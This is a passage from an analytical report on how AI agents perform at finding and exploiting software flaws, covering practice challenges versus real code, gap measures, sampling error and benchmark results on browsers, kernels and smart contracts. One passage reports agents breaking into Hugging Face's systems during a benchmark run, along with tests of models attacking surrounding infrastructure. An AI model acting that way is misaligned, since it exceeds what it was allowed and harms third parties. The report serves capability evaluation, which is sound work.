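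Even within a single program, giving a model more code to search can also make it less likely to find a flaw. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gave OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code, which contained a flaw he had already found. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, but in only 1 when he gave it about 12,000 lines. In this test, o3 had no tools and had to read all the code at once. Agents can choose which files to open, so the amount of code should affect them less.

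Hints about where to look came into dispute after Anthropic published flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the security company AISLE isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, all of which detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, the models had also received a description of what to look for. For *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, another security company, tested models on a Mythos-found flaw with less help. None found it when given more code than the function containing it, and none found it reliably even when given only that function. Semgrep concluded that models need a precise description to find the flaw reliably. Both companies sell security products, but both sets of results indicate that choosing where to look is much of the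 work.

Isolating the code also removes the doubt about whether it contains a flaw. In the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter noted that AISLE's models reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported one in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired version. At those rates, if half of all functions had a flaw, 60% of reports would be correct. If only one function in 1,000 had a flaw, the models would raise about 666 false alarms for each correct report. A model that does very well on a task with a guaranteed flaw could therefore be almost useless for searching a large program.

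With newer agents, a written description of the flaw seems to matter less. Wijayadi and colleagues gave compiled programs, without source code, to agents built on three models from 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. A description did not help the GPT-5.6 agent, which succeeded on 24% of 50 tasks without one and 20% with one. Having the repaired version of the program for comparison did help, raising its successes from two of 20 tasks (10%) to five (25%).

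Across all 100 tasks, the same agent triggered the intended flaw in 88% but produced a working exploit in only 20%. Finding the flaw was no longer its main problem, so more information about the location could not help much. However, the agents knew that each program had a flaw.

### Flawed machines among sound ones

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 17 isolated machines, each with one known web flaw, and on seven groups of machines. The models tested are now about a year old.

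| Model | Isolated machines | Groups of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 16% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to machines without flaws, which agents waste time investigating. This is plausible, but the test's design does not isolate that effect. *PACEbench* (2025), which first described the test, shows that only two of the seven groups contain any machines without flaws.

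The groups contain 19 flawed machines in total, and the reported scores match whole numbers out of 19, which suggests that Gemini 3 Pro broke into 3 of them. Only 4 of the 19 share a group with sound machines. Even if Gemini failed on all 4, it would have broken into only 3 of the other 15, or 20%, far below its 47% on isolated machines. Having sound machines in a group therefore cannot explain most of Gemini's decline, although it could explain GPT-5.2's small decline.

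The step limit may have mattered more. An agent had 80 steps for an isolated machine and 150 for a group, which usually had three flawed machines, so it had about 50 steps for each. Some of the decline could be due to having fewer steps per machine rather than to confusion.

Mai and colleagues varied distraction more systematically by putting one flawed service on each machine alongside up to seven harmless ones, such as ordinary web servers and databases. The table shows how often their TermiAgent scaffold took control of the machine.

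| Model | No harmless services | Seven harmless services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40% | 72% |

Success rates don't consistently fall as harmless services are added. The researchers tested all 30 machines with no harmless services but only a random 50 of the 120 with seven, and a lucky sample may explain why two models did better with more of them. The scaffold, TermiAgent, also has a large library of ready-made exploits and shows the model only the notes relevant to its current step. Without this selection of notes, Qwen3-30B lost 79 of its 118 successes, and the largest losses were on the machines with the most services. Harmless services can therefore confuse a model, but a good scaffold prevents much of the confusion.

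### Protections switched on

Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that their GPT-5.6 agent had exploited, rebuilt them with standard mitigations and let the agent try again. It exploited only two. This drop exaggerates the effect of mitigations, because some of the original 20 successes were lucky and the agent would have failed to repeat them even on the unprotected programs.

The researchers' other results give a rough idea of how much luck was involved. On a set of 20 tasks, the agent succeeded in 11.7% of single runs and at least once in two runs on 20% of tasks. It therefore succeeded in both of two runs on about

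2 × 11.7% − 20% = 3.4%

of tasks. Dividing 3.4% by 11.7% gives a 29% chance that a success would happen again. At that rate, repeating the 20 successful attacks without mitigations would have produced about 6 exploits. A drop from 6 to 2 is still substantial, but it is much less dramatic than a drop from 20 to 2, and all these numbers are small. The researchers themselves warn that chance and technical failures contributed to the result.

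The same caution applies to ExploitGym, because Wang and colleagues also repeated only the successful attacks. Mitigations reduced successes from 157 to 45 for Claude Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5.

Evidence on firewalls, which filter suspicious web traffic, is unclear. Liu and colleagues placed current firewalls in front of three targets. They write that no model got through, but their results table lists one success out of three for three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

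None of these paired tests includes a defender who notices the attack and reacts. In the break-in at Wiz's customer, a monitoring alert exposed the attacker.

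## How to measure whether the gap is narrowing

The gap between how well agents attack practice code and how well they attack real code can shrink on one measure and grow on another. It can also shrink just because agents have run out of practice tasks to improve on, or because researchers gave the newer agent more tries.

### Four measures

Let *p* be an agent's success rate on practice code and *r* its success rate on real code.

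- The difference in percentage points is *p* − *r*.
- The ratio of success rates is *p*/*r*.
- The difference in log-odds is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds, or successes per failure, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- The time lag is how much later agents reached a given success rate on real code than on practice code.

In AutoAdvExBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 practice defenses and failed on 6, so its odds of success were 3. It broke 6 real defenses and failed on 45, so its odds were about 0.13. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.10 and −2.01, so the gap is 3.1 in log-odds.

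The table applies the first three measures to the results of Carlini and colleagues. It also includes the ratio of failure rates, (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*), an equally natural way to express the gap as a ratio.

| Agent | Practice | Real | Points | Ratio of successes | Ratio of failures | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 12% | 63 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 22% | 33 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
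| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% | 49 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Strongest ensemble | 87% | 37% | 50 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on real code was 13%, as in the July version, its gap was 62 percentage points, or 3.0 in log-odds.

On every measure, the gap narrowed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and widened again with Opus 4. How Opus 4 compares with the ensemble depends on the measure. The ensemble's gap is smaller than Opus 4's by the ratio of successes, clearly larger by the ratio of failures, and almost equal in points.

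A gap measured in percentage points must be small when success rates are near 0% or 100%. GPT-4o had no gap because it broke almost nothing, and an agent that broke everything would have no gap either. The same problem arises in public health. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) compared rich and poor people's access to care in 43 countries. The gap in professional care at childbirth was 17 points in Bangladesh and 48 in India, but only 8% of births in Bangladesh had such care, so the gap there could hardly have been larger.

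The ratio between two groups' rates depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In Brazil, rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have a skilled person at the birth, but poor women were over 20 times as likely to give birth without one. The two ratios also tend to move in opposite directions as success becomes more common. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, gives the example of an exam that 20% of one group and 37% of another fail. If the examiners lower the pass mark so that only 5% and 13% fail, the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.6 and the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09, although nobody's ability has changed.

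The difference in log-odds avoids both problems. Counting failures instead of successes only reverses its sign, and the difference doesn't have to shrink as success rates approach 0% or 100%. But near those extremes, one more success can change it a lot. An agent that breaks 13 of 24 practice defenses instead of 12 gains 0.17 in log-odds, while one that breaks 23 instead of 22 gains 0.74. An agent that breaks all 24 has infinite log-odds.

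Researchers already use time lags to compare models. According to *Open-weight models*, an October 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the best downloadable model is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The lag can depend on the task. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on long attacks through simulated networks.

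Knowing the lag between practice code and real code would help defenders estimate how long they have after a practice score rises. But the lag depends on the speed of progress as well as the difficulty of the code. If models gain 3 log-odds a year, a constant gap of 3 log-odds means a lag of one year. If progress becomes twice as fast, the lag falls to six months, even though real code is as hard as before relative to practice code. Defenders also can't calculate the lag until scores on real code reach the earlier practice score. No agent had broken 75% of the real defenses by July 2025, so the lag behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's practice score was still unknown.

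### How a constant gap can appear to close

A simple model shows how the other measures behave when relative difficulty stays the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

*C* is the AI model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* is lower when a benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. The function *σ* converts log-odds back into a success rate. Its graph is S-shaped, so a steadily improving model gains points slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

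Suppose practice code and real code both have a slope of 1, and real code's difficulty is 3 higher. An agent's log-odds of success are then 3 lower on real code, however capable the agent is.

| Practice | Real | Points | Ratio of successes | Ratio of failures | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 9 | 18 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 50% | 5% | 45 | 11 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 82% | 18% | 64 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
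| 95% | 49% | 46 | 2.0 | 10 | 3 |
| 99% | 83% | 16 | 1.2 | 17 | 3 |

As agents improve, the gap widens to 64 points and then shrinks to 16, even though the relative difficulty of the code stays the same. Someone who began measuring at 82% and 18% would see the gap narrow sharply, but would see it widen throughout if they used the ratio of failures instead.

The AutoAdvExBench ensemble breaks 87% of the practice defenses and 37% of the real ones, a gap of 50 percentage points, or 2.4 log-odds. If the gap in log-odds stayed constant, the gap in points would already be past its widest and would shrink as agents improved. An agent that broke 99% of the practice defenses would break about 90% of the real ones, a gap of only 9 points. Better models should therefore narrow the gap in points even if real code keeps all of its extra difficulty.

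The change in percentage points still matters. An agent that can break 83% of real targets is far more dangerous than one that can break 18%, regardless of how the gap in log-odds changes. But we can judge that danger from the success rate on real code, without comparing it with practice code.

Some evidence supports equal slopes as a rough description of agents. *Messier* (2026) applies an equal-slope formula, the Rasch model, to agents' results on individual tasks, and its ranking of models broadly agrees with Epoch AI's. However, Ho and colleagues gave each benchmark its own slope. With slopes *α*ₚ for practice code and *α*ᵣ for real code, each extra unit of capability changes the gap in log-odds by *α*ₚ − *α*ᵣ. If real targets vary more in difficulty than exercises do, which seems likely, *α*ᵣ is smaller than *α*ₚ and the gap in log-odds grows as models improve, even if no target becomes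 harder.

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Measuring the gap while agents still fail on almost all real code may likewise overestimate it.

### Sampling error

Chance has a large effect on samples as small as those in AutoAdvExBench. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To get the standard error of a difference between two independent results, one squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap this gives

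√(0.75 × 0.25/24 + 0.118 × 0.882/51) ≈ 0.099

or 9.9 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives 11.7 points. The gap fell by 31 points between the two models, and the standard error of that fall is

√(9.9² + 11.7²) ≈ 15.3 points

With the usual margin of about two standard errors in each direction, the gap fell by 31 points, give or take 30, so the true change could be anywhere from close to zero to about 60 points. The fall from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 is even less certain, at 14 points, give or take 28.

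The calculation treats all the samples as independent, but both models attacked the same defenses, so comparing the results defense by defense is more precise. In the detailed results from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke seven practice defenses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke two that Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't. Of the real defenses, five were broken only by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none only by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using these counts reduces the margin of error from 30 points to about 24, but many of the practice defenses seem to be near-duplicates, and allowing for that raises it to about 27. The gap probably narrowed between these two models, but the amount is unknown.

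Only about 10 of the 31 points came from better results on real code, and the rest came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poor results on practice code.

The right margin of error depends on what is being estimated. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The margin for the larger population is wider because the benchmark is only a sample from it. Conclusions about real code in general require this wider margin, which still doesn't cover code of a different kind from the code in the benchmark.

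Small samples also affect newer tests. NIST gave its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models, because the Kimi K3 estimate came only from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

Other benchmarks besides AutoAdvExBench may also include impossible tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks and has to estimate the highest possible score on some of them. It caps CyberGym, which tests whether agents can trigger known flaws, at 95%, because about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. Epoch AI suspects that the real maximum is even lower.

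The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is much lower, because many flaws that crash a program don't let an attacker run code. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that an exploit is possible for an estimated 60–70% of the flaws with mitigations off. Epoch AI used 65%, which makes about 584 of the 898 tasks feasible. Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all tasks but about 27% of the feasible ones. Using the full 60–70% range, its success rate on feasible tasks could be from 25% to 29%.

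Nobody has a list of the feasible tasks, because the benchmark doesn't include a working exploit for each one. Wang and colleagues counted 239 tasks that at least one agent solved across all their runs, including the six-hour ones. The highest achievable score is therefore at least 239 of the 898 tasks, or about 27%, but it could be much higher.

The gap can look permanent if success rates aren't corrected for the ceiling on real code. An agent that exploited every feasible flaw in ExploitGym and solved 99% of a set of practice tasks would have raw scores of 65% and 99%, a gap of 34 points or 4.0 in log-odds. That log-odds gap is wider than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, even though the agent could not have done better on real code. Dividing each success rate by its ceiling before comparing them corrects for this, but the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the ceiling.

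A ceiling on practice code has the opposite effect. Once agents have solved every solvable practice task, only the score on real code can rise, and any rise narrows the gap in points.

### Repeated runs, extra tries and new scaffolds

An agent's score also varies when nothing about the test changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had agents built on three models attempt the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of several setups. Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some variation remained even when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice. Runs usually diverged early, and small differences then led to quite different approaches.

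Scores on smaller benchmarks are noisier. A typical standard deviation in this experiment was about 1.5 points. If security agents are equally inconsistent, the standard deviation would be about 7 points on 24 tasks and 5 points on 51, so running the same agent on AutoAdvExBench again could easily change its gap by 8 points.

Real results also show that extra tries can shrink a gap. Bjarnason and colleagues report that counting a task as solved if any of five tries succeeded, instead of allowing one try, raised one agent's score from 34.4% to 52.9% and a stronger agent's from 63.5% to 76.2%. The difference fell from 29 points to 23. It was 34 points when a task counted only if all five tries succeeded. This compares two agents on the same tasks, but extra tries could affect the gap between one agent's scores on practice code and real code in the same way. Using log-odds doesn't remove the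 problem, since the difference is still 1.0 if any of five tries can succeed, 1.2 with one try and 1.7 if all five must succeed.

Developers don't give models a standard number of tries. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI scores its CTFs by whether the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries, while ExploitGym allows one. Comparing the two scores would exaggerate the gap, because the model gets eleven extra tries on practice code. Time limits can also exaggerate it, because exploiting real code tends to take longer. In ExploitGym, the two strongest models ran out of time on 24% and 36% of tasks.

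The scaffold can matter more than any of this. In the programming experiment, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. That 29-point difference is about as large as the fall in the AutoAdvExBench gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Messier* deals with this by keeping only the best scaffold for each model on each benchmark. This is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, but it favors popular benchmarks, many of them CTFs, because people have tried more scaffolds on them.

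### A test for claims of narrowing

A convincing claim that the gap has narrowed would meet three conditions.

- **Same tasks.** The older and newer agents attack the same practice code and the same real code.
- **Same budget.** They get the same number of tries, the same limits on time and computation, and the same scaffold unless the claim is about scaffolds too.
- **Both sides below the ceiling.** On practice code and on real code, both agents score well above zero and well below the highest possible score.

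If a comparison meets these conditions, the gap in log-odds should also have fallen by more than its margin of error, and the fall should be due to the newer agent doing better on real code. With success rates of around 82% and 18%, measuring a change in the gap to within 1 log-odds requires about 100 practice tasks and 100 real ones, if the samples are independent, so AutoAdvExBench is too small.

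## Success on practice challenges and on known flaws in real software

Without AutoAdvExBench results for the models of 2026, estimating the current gap requires combining separate tests of practice code and real code. The best agents now solve almost everything in the standard practice tests. When told about a flaw in real software, they can usually make the program crash. They less often turn such a flaw into a working exploit, but this ability has improved very quickly in 2026.

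### Practice challenges

The 40 puzzles in Cybench come from four competitions for skilled players. The fastest human team's time on each puzzle ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In the first tests of models, in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving about 17% of the puzzles. Without help, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the puzzles when it had 30 tries at each, and in April Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge.

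Scores on OpenAI's internal CTFs rose even faster, by 49 percentage points in three months. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 27% of the challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. The second model is a version of GPT-5.1 built for long programming jobs, so some of the improvement may come from specialization. Both scores count a challenge as solved if any of 12 tries succeeded.

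AISI sorts its practice tasks into tiers by how much experience a person would need. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In 2025, AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level task, which usually requires a person with more than ten years of experience. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks. This tier is one of the few practice tests on which a model of that generation still had clear room to improve.

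Live competitions use new puzzles, so a model can't have memorized the solutions. Anthropic entered Claude in several in 2025. Claude finished in the top 3% at picoCTF, a competition aimed at students, but made almost no progress in the qualifying round for DEF CON's competition, one of the hardest in the world. The agents that Lee and colleagues entered in live competitions that year also solved few puzzles.

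The size of the gap between attacking practice code and attacking real code depends on which practice code is used, because practice code varies enormously in difficulty. In 2025, Claude would have had a wide gap if the practice code came from picoCTF, but it might have had none if the practice code came from the DEF CON qualifier, because it would have failed at both the qualifier and real code.

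Newer models have closed much of the remaining gap to a perfect score on practice challenges. Irregular measured success rates of 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of short vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, which resemble practice challenges. Because models now score near the maximum on so many practice tests, most of the information about recent progress comes from real code.

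### Five tests on real software

Evaluators have built several tests from flaws that developers have already fixed. In most, the agent gets the old, faulty version of the software and some information about the flaw. Anthropic developed SCONE-bench with outside research fellows, using smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain).

| Test | Flaws | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
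|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 in open-source programs | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one |
| CVE-Bench | 40 serious flaws in web applications | A running application and a goal, with or without a description | Any of eight kinds of harm, such as reading private files |
| ExploitBench | 41 in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser | The faulty version and the patch | Up to 16 achievements, ending with running unauthorized code |
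| ExploitGym | 898 in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorized code through the assigned flaw |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 version | 12 in smart contracts | The contract, without a description of the flaw | Money stolen in a simulation |

In SCONE-bench and one version of CVE-Bench, the agent has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. In the other tests, it starts with information that an attacker could get only after someone disclosed the flaw.

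### Crashing real programs

CyberGym has the most lenient definition of success, and the best score on it has risen by more than 70 points in roughly a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first tests in 2025, triggered about 12% of the flaws. Opus 4.6 triggered about 66% in February 2026. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 85.6%, within ten points of the 95% that Epoch AI treats as the highest possible score.

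CyberGym scores are too generous to compare with CTF scores, because CyberGym counts a crash as a success, while a CTF player has to complete the attack to get the flag. If a crash counted as a successful attack, models would do almost as well on real code as on practice code.

CVE-Bench is stricter because the agent has to do actual harm. In early 2025, the best agent succeeded on up to 13% of the benchmark's 40 flaws. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI had dropped CVE-Bench as saturated. Here too, agents went from failing on most real flaws to exploiting nearly all the feasible ones in about a year and a half. Attacks on web applications usually don't have to get past memory randomization or a browser sandbox, which may be why CVE-Bench became too easy while tests on browsers and operating systems were still hard.

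### Writing exploits for browsers and operating systems

ExploitGym is the largest of the tests that require a full exploit. It includes 520 flaws in ordinary programs from 161 projects, such as the video software FFmpeg and the encryption software OpenSSL. The remaining flaws are in V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193), the core of the operating system. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results with mitigations off and a two-hour limit per task.

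| Model | Release | Successes, of 898 | Success rate | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 15 | 1.7% | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 54 | 6.0% | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 120 | 13.4% | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 157 | 17.5% | 107 | 38 | 12 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 tasks and GLM-5.1, a downloadable model, solved 4.

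Both Claude models used the same scaffold, Claude Code, on the same tasks with the same time limit, and successes rose tenfold in two months of releases. Successes by OpenAI's models more than doubled in one month, also with an unchanged scaffold, Codex CLI. These increases therefore come from the models rather than the scaffolds.

Most of ExploitGym's flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, so comparing the two benchmarks shows how much a model's success rate depends on whether it has to trigger a flaw or exploit it. GPT-5.5 triggered 82% of the flaws in CyberGym but wrote exploits for 71 of the 520 in ExploitGym, or 14%. Opus 4.6 triggered about 66% and exploited about 2%. Both benchmarks use real code, and ExploitGym gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because many of these flaws probably don't allow an attacker to run code,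 but that can't explain why Mythos Preview succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.6.

How models rank also depends on the type of target. Mythos Preview did better overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many flaws in the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 could have ranked first on a benchmark with more kernel tasks.

The cost of a successful exploit fell as the models improved. Wang and colleagues estimated the average cost per task. Using their estimates to divide the total cost of a run, including failures, by the number of successes gives about $1,300 per exploit for Opus 4.6, $420 for GPT-5.4 and $260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt on average than the other two models, but it succeeded so much more often that each exploit cost less.

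These scores exclude attacks through a flaw other than the assigned one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with those attacks included, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and Opus 4.6 captured 36. By that count, Mythos Preview succeeded about 6 times as often as Opus 4.6, instead of 10 times. The totals are arguably the better guide to danger, because an attacker can use any flaw that works, but the scores limited to the assigned flaw better measure whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw.

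Agents can also look for a way around the task. During one run of ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on this incident, in which researchers gave models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's later announcement of Astra gives 48% for Sol. Anyone comparing scores on hard benchmarks therefore needs to know whether the evaluator checked how the agent got the flag.

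### With mitigations on

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview still solved 45 tasks, or 5.0% of the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.5 solved 21, or 2.3%. Mythos Preview therefore did slightly worse against protected software than GPT-5.4 had done against unprotected software.

The stronger model kept 29% of its successes, and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. If this difference is real, mitigations stop a smaller share of attacks as models improve, and scores on protected software will rise proportionally faster than scores on unprotected software. But the difference is only slightly more than two standard errors. The two models also succeeded on different tasks, and mitigations may work better on some tasks than on others.

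### Later scores on ExploitGym

OpenAI has tested newer models on its revised version of ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 22.0% for Claude Opus 5, 28.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. The two Fable scores come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. The comparison doesn't include the newer Fable 5.2.

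In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that about 65% of the benchmark's flaws are exploitable. If that also holds for the revised set, GPT-6 Cyber exploits about three-quarters of the exploitable flaws.

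OpenAI's scores from different months are not directly comparable. Neowin reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. In August, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym (quoted in Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026). But the November figure for GPT-5.6 Cyber is only 32.1%, so OpenAI must have changed either the test or the way it ran the models. The comparison of GPT-6 Cyber with its predecessor is probably sound, since OpenAI reported both scores together. The rise from Wang and colleagues' 13.4% for GPT-5.5 to 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, however, reflects both better models and different test conditions.

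OpenAI has run a much larger study on the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 with the same research setup. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 588 of the 948 exploited flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360 were known. The 55% isn't directly comparable with a benchmark score, because it covers only flaws that the model had already reproduced. Even so, in Wang and colleagues' tests seven months earlier, no model exploited more than 22 of 193 kernel flaws, although the agents had an input that triggered each one.

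### A browser benchmark that went from hard to solved

ExploitBench was saturated within about four months. It has 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, with its sandbox switched on. The agent gets the patch, which shows where the flaw is, and can take up to 300 turns. Software checks each of the 16 achievements and repeats the attack under varied conditions, so an exploit that works once by luck will not pass.

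In the first results, published in May 2026, every model could trigger the flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress toward an exploit inside the sandbox, and that only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Mythos Preview ran unauthorized code through 21 of the 41 flaws at least once in six tries per flaw. No other model did so with the standard scaffold, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

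One of Mythos Preview's exploits was more reliable than any that people had published for the same flaw. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's two creators, had discussed the plan it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had rejected it as too complex. Lee found no public information on the technique, so memorization is an unlikely explanation, at least for this flaw.

According to OpenAI, by September GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, Claude Opus 5 70% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The first two scores may not be comparable with 21 out of 41 (51%). When OpenAI introduced Sol, it called the model "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, which suggests that OpenAI's percentages include partial credit for incomplete attacks. Astra's score is comparable either way, because 100% means that it completed every attack.

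OpenAI thought Astra's training data might have contained information about these older flaws, so it built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that set. Its perfect score on the older flaws therefore probably overstates how well it can exploit V8 flaws that are new to it.

### Money stolen from smart contracts

SCONE-bench largely avoids this problem, because real attackers exploited all 12 contracts in its 2026 version after the models' training data ended. In simulations, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. It was the only model to exploit all 12, each at least once in eight tries.

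Mythos Preview's lead may have been much smaller in number of contracts than in dollars, because a few contracts holding a lot of money can dominate a dollar total. Cheng and colleagues name one contract that only Mythos Preview exploited and another that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited. Opus 4.7 therefore exploited at most 11 of the 12 and the other models at most 10, but they could have been close to those limits. The dollar total is relevant to the harm an attacker could do, but it can't be converted into a success rate and compared with a CTF score.

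A model exploited all 12 real smart contracts in a test without being told what the flaws were. Smart contracts are usually much smaller than a browser or an operating system, but the result suggests that real code of a manageable size may already be about as easy for the best agents to attack as practice code. This conclusion is tentative because the test had so few tasks, with only eight tries at each.

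### From patches to exploits in Firefox and Windows

Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser gave the first clear sign that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Researchers gave agents flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 to exploit. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

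These numbers count successful attempts, and an agent may exploit the same flaw many times. If a few flaws are much easier than the rest, a model that can exploit them will succeed repeatedly. The 90-fold difference therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could exploit 90 times as many flaws.

In a later study of different flaws, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models security patches for Firefox and Windows and measured whether the models could work backward from the patch to an exploit. Attackers have done this by hand for decades, but it used to take specialists weeks. The models had three tries at each flaw.

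For Firefox, the researchers used 18 flaws in the JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent received the developers' change to the source code, the name of the affected component, the flaw's severity rating, and versions of the engine with and without the change. It had no internet access and no description of the flaw. It first had to produce an input that crashed only the faulty version. In a second stage, the agent started with an input that caused the crash and had to read a secret file that code in the engine should not be able to reach.

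The Windows test used 21 kernel flaws that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. Because Windows is closed-source, the agent had only the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short public notice. To succeed fully, it had to gain complete control of the machine from an ordinary user account, on a current version of Windows Server with the kernel's mitigations in place.

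| Model | Firefox crashes, of 18 | Firefox exploits, of 18 | Windows crashes, of 21 | Windows exploits, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

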